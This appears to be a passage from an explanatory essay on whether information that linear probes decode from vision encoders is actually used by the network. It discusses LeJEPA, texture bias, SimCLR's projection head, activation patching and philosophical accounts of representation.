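Here τ<sub>g</sub><sup>2</sup> reflects how steeply the labels change across the feature space, and *J*(*p*) reflects how steeply the density of points changes. A sloping density causes bias because more neighbours lie on the crowded side of a new point, which pulls the average towards their labels. The Fisher information *J*(*p*) is at least the sum of the 1/λ<sub>k</sub> and equals it only for a Gaussian. Since that sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, the isotropic Gaussian minimises the bias.

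The theorem has fairly narrow conditions. It assumes a fixed total feature variance, a small radius and smooth labels, and it covers bias but not the errors from having few neighbours. The standard k-NN score uses a fixed number of neighbours and cosine similarity instead of a radius. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the bias of a related method that weights neighbours by distance.

More importantly, the theorem assumes that the labels are a function of the features, and therefore that the features contain the relevant information. The encrypting encoder described earlier could convert its output into Gaussian random numbers, which would give its features the ideal distribution, but a probe would still score at chance. If the ImageNet categories are equally common, the imaginary encoder of those categories also meets the condition for linear probes, because its features vary equally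 in all 999 directions in which they vary, even though they contain no information except the category.

LeJEPA therefore combines two losses. One makes the features of different crops of a photograph agree, as in DINO. The other, called SIGReg, projects a batch of features onto random directions and compares each set of projections with a bell curve. If all one-dimensional projections of a distribution are standard Gaussians, the whole distribution is an isotropic Gaussian. For each direction, SIGReg computes

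$$EP = N \int \left| \hat{\varphi}(t) - \varphi(t) \right|^2 w(t)\, dt$$

where *N* is now the number of images in the batch, the two φ's are the characteristic functions of the projections and of the bell curve, and *w* is a weighting. A characteristic function is the average of *e*<sup>itz</sup> over the values *z*, and it identifies a distribution uniquely. The second loss also prevents the encoder from giving every photograph the same features, so LeJEPA works without DINO's teacher network. But the first loss still depends on the chosen crops and distortions, so the choice of augmentations continues to favour some labels over others.

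A ViT-H trained this way reaches 79% on ImageNet with a linear probe, well below the 86.6% of DINOv3's smaller ViT-L, though DINOv3's training set was far larger. On eight other datasets, with all the labels, LeJEPA's ViT-L averages 79.5%, compared with 78.5% for I-JEPA's ViT-H, which has twice as many weights and trained for three times as many passes over its data. LeJEPA does better on textures, aircraft, cars, flowers and food, and worse on pets and both CIFAR datasets. An improved I-JEPA has a higher average than either LeJEPA model in the comparison, whether the probe gets one labelled image per class, ten or all of them. The theory's promise of good worst-case performance is hard to check on eight familiar datasets, and these results don't show a clear advantage across unknown labels.

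LeJEPA's training loss predicts linear-probe accuracy unusually well. Across runs with different settings, their rank correlation was about 0.85, and correcting for the relative weight of the loss's two terms raised it to nearly 0.99. Developers could therefore choose among runs without labels, although Balestriero and LeCun needed labelled results to find the correction.

Small encoders trained on 11,000 galaxy images did better than DINOv2 and DINOv3 when probed for ten galaxy types. The DINO models had been trained on much larger collections of everyday photographs.

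## Why decodable information need not be used by the model

Even when researchers specify the labels, the probe and the baseline, a high probe score doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the decoded information to compute its outputs.

### What "use" can mean for an encoder

A network trained to classify photographs uses a feature if the feature affects the category it outputs. It is less clear what using a feature would mean for a self-supervised encoder, which has no such task once researchers have frozen it and discarded the layers that sat on top during training.

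Information in a layer can be "used" in three senses. It can affect later layers, though this sense doesn't apply to the encoder's last layer, which most probes read. It can affect the pretext output, such as the pixels that MAE's decoder predicts, but testing for that requires reattaching the part of the model discarded after pretraining. It can also affect a separate system that reads the features, such as an image search engine or a language model that answers questions about pictures.

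A property can be used in one of these senses but not in another. For example, MAE's decoder needs the colour of the wall behind a dog to fill in hidden patches of wall, but a dog-breed classifier that uses the same encoder's features does not.

The probe also reads the features. If this counted as use, all decodable information would be used by definition, so whether information is used is only an interesting question for systems built for a purpose other than probing.

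### A coordinate that no later weight touches

Imagine a layer that outputs three features for each photograph of a dog. The third is 1 if the dog is asleep and −1 if it is awake. The next layer computes two weighted sums:

$$u_1 = z_1 + z_2 + 0 \cdot z_3, \qquad u_2 = z_1 - z_2 + 0 \cdot z_3$$

A linear probe that puts all its weight on *z*<sub>3</sub> identifies sleeping dogs with 100% accuracy. But setting *z*<sub>3</sub> to any other value would not change *u*<sub>1</sub> or *u*<sub>2</sub>, and everything the network computes afterwards depends only on those two numbers.

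The ignored information needn't sit in a single feature. If a layer multiplies *d* features by a matrix *W* to get a smaller number of sums, *m*, then there are at least *d* − *m* independent directions *v* for which *Wv* = 0. Moving the features any distance *t* along such a direction changes nothing:

$$W(z + t v) = W z$$

A layer that reduces 2,048 features to 128 discards at least 1,920 directions, but a probe on the 2,048 features can use all of them.

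Training may leave in place directions that the model doesn't use. If no later weight uses a feature, the loss doesn't depend on it and provides no gradient through it to the weights that produce it. A penalty on large weights would shrink the feature, but a probe with normalised inputs doesn't depend on its scale. Some decodable properties are also present before training, as the random-initialisation baselines showed.

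A model can also use information that a linear probe can't decode. In the earlier example of four clusters, a linear probe scores about 50%, but a later nonlinear layer could multiply the two features and base its whole output on the product. Linear decodability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for use, and only experiments can show how far the two differ in real networks.

### Shape information in networks that classify by texture

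One such experiment relies on pictures in which an object's shape and its texture belong to different categories. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 of them with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the textures of another. One picture shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories, and the researchers computed a shape bias from the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

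$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while four networks trained on ImageNet's labels scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. So for an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture, the networks mostly answered "elephant" where people answered "cat".

These networks might have lost the information about shape, or kept it and given it little weight. To find out, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, fitted linear probes to the frozen layers of AlexNet. One probe predicted each picture's shape category and another its texture category. On the last convolutional layer, the probes reached 77.9% accuracy for shape and 65.6% for texture, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

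The same AlexNet's answers matched the shape in 19.3% of the pictures and the texture in 32.1%, a shape bias of 37.5%. Shape was easier to decode from this network than texture, but texture had more influence on its output. A second AlexNet, trained on random crops of varying size instead of central crops, had a shape bias of 28.2%, but the probe accuracies come from the first.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
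|---|---|---|
| Shape decoded by a linear probe (%) | 77.9 | 66.2 |
| Texture decoded by a linear probe (%) | 65.6 | 80.9 |
| Network's own answer matches the shape (%) | 19.3 | 15.7 |
| Network's own answer matches the texture (%) | 32.1 | 44.9 |
| Shape bias (%) | 37.5 | 25.9 |

The gap between 77.9% and 19.3% exaggerates the mismatch. The shape probe was trained to predict shape from pictures with conflicting shape and texture cues. AlexNet's output layers were trained on ordinary photographs, where shape and texture nearly always agree and either is enough. The pictures are also hard to label by texture, and people told to do so got only 14.2% right.

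Shape clearly affects AlexNet's output, though much less than its decodability would suggest. If AlexNet ignored shape, and its non-texture answers fell evenly over the 15 remaining categories, about 4.5% of all its answers would match the shape by chance, far below the observed 19.3%. Some shape information is also lost before the output. Shape became less decodable and texture more so through AlexNet's fully connected layers, which lie between the convolutional layers and the output. In ResNet-50, shape became less decodable when the network averaged its features over positions.

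The influence of shape depends on training. Hermann and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2% by adding colour distortion, blur and noise to the photographs, using larger crops and training for longer. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

How much decodable information influences a decision also depends on the classifier applied to the features. The same study froze the convolutional layers of self-supervised networks and trained new classifiers on top with ImageNet's labels. For an AlexNet pretrained to recognise how far an image had been rotated, the shape bias was 47.0% with a three-layer classifier and 51.1% with a linear one. A nearest-neighbour vote on the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, using features from a ResNet-50 trained with labels, matched the texture category for 60.5% of pictures and the shape category for 4.3%. An image search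 engine built on those features would retrieve mostly by texture, even if a linear probe could also decode shape from them.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, object to measuring shape only through a network's answers, because its hidden layers may contain more shape information than the answers show. They compared each feature's responses to the two pictures in pairs that shared either a shape or a texture, and estimated that 349 of ResNet-50's 2,048 features encode shape and 692 encode texture. After training on restyled photographs, where texture no longer predicts the category, the estimates were 536 for shape and 477 for texture. The absolute numbers are hard to interpret. A version of the network that can only process patches of 9 by 9 pixels was still estimated to have 276 shape features, although it can't register the outline of a whole object. Each same-shape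 pair was one photograph in two styles, so the two pictures probably also shared small local edges.

### What SimCLR's projection head removes

AlexNet learned from labels, but a similar comparison is possible in a self-supervised network trained with SimCLR, between the features that researchers evaluate and the output of the projection head, which the pretext task depends on. SimCLR's loss is lower when the projection head produces similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph, so information about the alterations in those outputs raises the loss.

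In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) suspected that the head removes this information while the encoder's features keep it. They trained SimCLR with some extra alterations, then trained small neural networks to identify the alteration from the features before or after the head. Both sets of features had 2,048 numbers, so neither had an advantage in size. All figures are accuracies in percent.

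| What the readout predicts | Guessing | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Original or with added noise | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| Original or filtered to show edges | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |
| Colour or greyscale | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |

A probe can predict rotation fairly well from the features before the projection head, but only at close to chance from the features after it. The results for noise and edge filtering are similar. Greyscale versions are still easy to identify after the head, so training didn't remove all the information it favored removing.

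Rotation can therefore have almost no direct effect on the comparison that SimCLR's loss makes, yet it is readable from the features that a benchmark would score. The pretext task may still use the encoder's information about rotation. Suppose the encoder outputs the angle *a* at which an object appears and the angle *r* by which training turned the photograph. The head could use *r* to cancel the rotation, outputting *a* − *r*, the object's original tilt. If training chose *r* at random, the head's output would contain no information about *r*, but changing *r* alone in the encoder's output would change the head's output by the same amount.

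Researchers would have to change the rotation information in the head's input and measure its output to tell whether the head ignores rotation or corrects for it. Chen and colleagues measured only what a readout could recover before and after the head.

Information that seems lost may instead have become harder to read. *Substance or Style* (2023) tested how well readouts can identify alterations to images from several kinds of features. On the output of another SimCLR model's projection head, replacing a linear probe with a network with one very wide hidden layer raised accuracy by 10.7 points on one version of the task and 5.8 on another. Readouts of equal width were still more accurate on the features before the head, so the head seems to remove or obscure much of this information.

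### Swapping tokens in a network that counts

Activation patching tests use directly, by changing a network's internal values partway through a computation. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on a source image and store its activations, the numbers that each layer outputs.
2. Run it on a target image that differs in some known way, such as having one object fewer.
3. During the second run, replace one token at one layer with the stored token from the same place, and let the remaining layers compute from there.
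4. Compare the new output with the outputs of the two ordinary runs.

If the output moves towards the source image's answer, the replaced token affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared this test with linear probes in a 12-layer vision transformer. The model was first trained on ImageNet's labels, then fine-tuned to count from one to ten black squares and rectangles on an empty background. It reached 100% accuracy. Every image patch was either completely black or completely empty.

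In the basic experiment, one image contains a square and a rectangle, and the other contains only the square. The network counts two objects in the first and one in the second. The researchers swapped tokens between these runs at each layer and measured how much the output favoured "two" over "one". They also fitted linear probes to predict the exact count from single tokens.

| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of the swap on the answer |
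|---|---|---|---|
| Object present in only one image | early | low | changes it |
| Object present in both images | middle | rising but imprecise | changes it |
| Object present in both images | final | above 90% | none |
| Class token | middle | above 90% | none |
| Class token | final | 100%, by the network's own classifier | changes it |

The second row is the most surprising because both images contain the square, so swapping its token doesn't add or remove an object. Yet in the middle layers, putting the square's token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from one to two, and the reverse swap changed it from two to one. The token evidently contained information about the rest of the picture, although probes couldn't recover the exact count from it. In the final layers, probes could recover the count more than 90% of the time, but swapping the token no longer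 affected the answer.

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the class token collects the count from the object tokens in the middle layers and that its answer is fixed by the end of the network. On this account, swapping the class token in the middle layers has no effect because later layers are still writing information into it.

Part of the final-layer result follows from the network's design. In a standard vision transformer, the classifier takes only the class token as input, so swapping patch tokens after the last attention step cannot change the output. A probe can still decode the count from those tokens, which makes them a real example of the imaginary third coordinate.

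In the layers just before that, a route still exists, and a swap without effect could mean that other tokens hold the same information. The probes could also decode the count from background patches in the final layers. If dozens of tokens contain the count, replacing one leaves the others intact, even if the network relies on them collectively. Replacing all the patch tokens at once would be a better test. In an image with four objects, the researchers swapped the tokens of two objects together and found no effect in the last three layers, but they left the background tokens unchanged.

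The claim that the middle-layer tokens are influential but hard to decode also needs care, because the probes had to choose among ten counts, while the basic swap only had to move the answer between one and two. A token might contain a rough signal for "more than one object" that is enough for the swap but of little use for choosing among ten counts. Results with more objects fit this reading. When the source image had three objects and the target only the rectangle, swapping the rectangle's token raised the answer from one to two, but never to three.

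Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images. The experiment used one trained network and one artificial task with 1,000 images, so it shows only that decodability need not match influence in a vision transformer. It is unknown how often the two differ in encoders trained on photographs without labels.

### Removing a decodable direction

Activation patching replaces a whole token, including everything in it that has nothing to do with the property of interest. A more selective method removes only what the probe reads. If *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and *m* is the average of *w* · *z* over many images, the altered features are

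$$z' = z - (w \cdot z - m)\, w$$

All images now have the same value along *w*, and their values in every perpendicular direction are unchanged. If the network's outputs change, something encoded along *w* affected them.

A null result is weaker evidence because the probe and the network may use different features to detect the same property. Suppose *y* is 1 for sleeping dogs and −1 for awake ones, the first feature equals *y*, and the second equals *y* plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best probe uses only the first feature, but the network's next layer might use only the second, whose sign matches *y* 97.7% of the time. Removing the probe's direction would then leave the network's output unchanged, even though the network uses information about whether the dog is asleep.

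One remedy is to fit a new probe to what remains, remove its direction, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. In this example, the second probe would find the second feature, and removing it would reduce the network's output to chance. But the "noise" in the second feature might be another property the network also needs, such as whether the lights are on. The procedure deletes both, so a drop in performance doesn't show which one mattered. Removing an equal number of random directions gives a baseline for general damage, but it can't separate the effects of two properties that share a direction.

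*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates further limits of interventions with examples from neuroscience and machine learning. When researchers disable attention heads in a network, later components can partly compensate, so a small effect may understate what the heads normally do. Large effects can also mislead. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region soon recover. The sudden change disturbs other circuits that can produce the song without that region. Patching results also vary with how researchers construct the altered images and score the output.

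Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If swapping a token changes the count from one to two, the token affects the count, but it could contain a count, a list of occupied positions or a signal that makes another part of the network count again. Each would produce different changes in later layers, which a researcher could test for.

### A language model that ignores what it could read

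When a multimodal model answers a question about an image wrongly, researchers can check whether its language model lacked the information or failed to use it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. For each wrong answer, they used a probe to test whether the model's image tokens contained evidence for both the object and the right answer. The probe found such evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. After allowing for the probe's mistakes, the researchers put the true figures at no less than 77.5% and 61.0%, assuming that the probe responds predictably when they obscure the object. Increasing the model's attention to the part of the image containing the object corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others.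 This supports the view that the models failed to use evidence they had, although most of the errors remained. The researchers probed the image tokens inside the language model's layers, after it had begun to process them, so the results don't directly measure what was decodable from the vision encoder's output.

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier. They train classifiers on recordings of brain activity to predict what a person is looking at. When a classifier succeeds, they often conclude that the activity represents what the classifier predicts. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this assumption the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false.

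In neuroscience, the argument that a brain region represents what a linear classifier can decode from it goes as follows. A successful classifier shows that recordings from the region contain information about the stimulus. A region represents something if it carries information about it in a form that other regions can use. As DiCarlo and Cox noted, a neuron can apply a linear rule. The brain should therefore be able to read whatever a linear classifier can, so the region probably represents it.

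Ritchie and colleagues reject the inference that the brain uses information because a classifier can decode it. They call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because they use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain does. For example, most cells in the visual area MT respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex, V1, do. Yet in one brain-scan study, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from MT. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would wrongly suggest that V1 is more specialised for motion than MT.

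Low accuracy doesn't prove that information is absent, either. Single-cell recordings in macaques show that certain brain areas strongly represent the identity of faces, but classifiers couldn't decode identity from scans of the same areas.

Ritchie and colleagues consider a link between decodable information and behaviour useful but insufficient evidence that the information is represented, because an area may correlate with behaviour only because it is connected to another area that guides the behaviour. In an experiment on recognising shapes, for example, classifiers could decode the category from two parts of the visual system. Decoding depended on whether the person answered correctly only in the lateral occipital complex, which makes that area a better candidate for guiding the answer. Ritchie and colleagues put more trust in models that predict details of behaviour from the arrangement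 of brain responses. For instance, people take longer to categorise an object if the brain's response to it lies close to the classifier's boundary.

The criticism applies only partly to vision encoders. A brain scan averages over many thousands of neurons, so a classifier may exploit patterns in the scan that no neuron receives as input. A probe on an encoder reads the same numbers that the next layer receives. If that layer computes weighted sums, as most do, it could in principle apply the probe's rule. Linear decodability is therefore better evidence that information is *usable* in an artificial network than in a brain. It still doesn't establish that the network uses the information, as the final-layer tokens in the counting network show.

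### Harding's conditions for representation

If decodability isn't enough for representation, something has to be added. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and applies them to language models. She divides a system that performs some task into an upstream part, which turns an input into activations, and a downstream part, which turns the activations into an output. The activations represent a property if they meet these conditions:

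- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations for a particular input could, at least in principle, represent the property incorrectly.

A probe can test the first condition. To test the second, Harding proposes an intervention that removes the information in whatever form the downstream part would read it and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged. The worked example of the two sleep features shows why the intervention must do both and how hard that is.

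The third condition concerns misrepresentation, which can explain a model's errors. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation is that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation requires a difference between representing a noun correctly and misrepresenting it as a verb. On Harding's account, an activation misrepresents a property if it leads the downstream part of the model, working as usual, to treat the input as having a label it doesn't have.

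In an earlier section, a probe labelled a husky as a wolf, and nothing determined whether the error came from the encoder or the probe. A fixed reader that normally responds correctly to the encoder's features helps with this problem, because we can then say that the features for this husky misrepresent it. We can't say this with a probe trained only for a test, because it has no established use to compare against.

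Harding's conditions are awkward to apply to a frozen encoder on its own. With no downstream part and no task, the encoder can neither meet nor fail the second condition. Nobody can therefore say whether DINO's final features represent dog breeds without naming a system that reads them, and the answer may differ between an image search engine and a language model. Harding presents the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition, so someone could accept them for complete systems and use another standard for encoders.

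### Is knowledge a capacity?

People who equate decodability with knowledge can object that it doesn't matter whether the information is used, because knowledge is a capacity and one can have a capacity without exercising it. Someone who knows the capital of Mongolia still knows it while asleep, and may never be asked about it. In the same way, an encoder could know a dog's breed even if nothing ever used the information.

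Some philosophical accounts of representation also refer to what a system could do. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, includes a condition that the system must be able to exploit the information in a way that fits its content. A map of Toronto meets this condition if one can navigate by it, but not if one can only use it to soak up spilled milk. Yetman's other conditions are more demanding, requiring that the information enable robust behaviour related to what it is about and that the internal state play a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman offers the list as sufficient for representation and doesn't claim that every item is necessary, so it neither supports nor refutes the view that the ability alone is enough. Yetman takes no position on whether representations amount to knowledge.

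The capacity reply depends on what "could use" means. On a strict reading, the network as it stands must be able to use the information, so the information must affect the output for at least one input. The sleeping person meets that standard, because someone can wake them and ask. On a looser reading, it is enough that someone could train a new reader to use the information.

Under the strict reading, LLaVA passes because it answered about 61% of the questions correctly, so it can evidently use information about colour, material and shape. Its errors look like lapses in using an ability it has. AlexNet also passes for shape, which affects a good share of its answers, though its output layers may be unable to use everything that the probe can. The case of rotation in SimCLR's pretext task is undecided because nobody has tested whether the projection head ignores the rotation or cancels it.

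The imaginary coordinate fails because its weight is zero for every input. The patch tokens at the end of the counting network fail for the same reason. The network as a whole knows how many objects there are, since its class token gives the right answer, but it would count just as well if the count were erased from those patch tokens.

On the looser reading, information counts as stored knowledge if a new reader could learn to use it. All the cases meet this standard, but so does an encoder that returns the image's pixels unchanged, as it did when the strongest probe set the standard. Requiring the new reader to be linear avoids this problem, but a linear probe already measures whether a linear reader could learn to use the information. The reply then restates the definition of knowledge as probe accuracy instead of defending it.

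The looser reading also credits the encoder alone with the ability to name a breed, but that ability belongs to the encoder and its trained probe together. Similarly, someone who owns an atlas can find out the capital of Mongolia, but they don't know it until they look it up.

The encoder itself has the lasting ability, described earlier, to make categories easy to separate. It does this for every image, whatever happens to the features afterwards, but recognising a category requires more than making it easy to separate from others.
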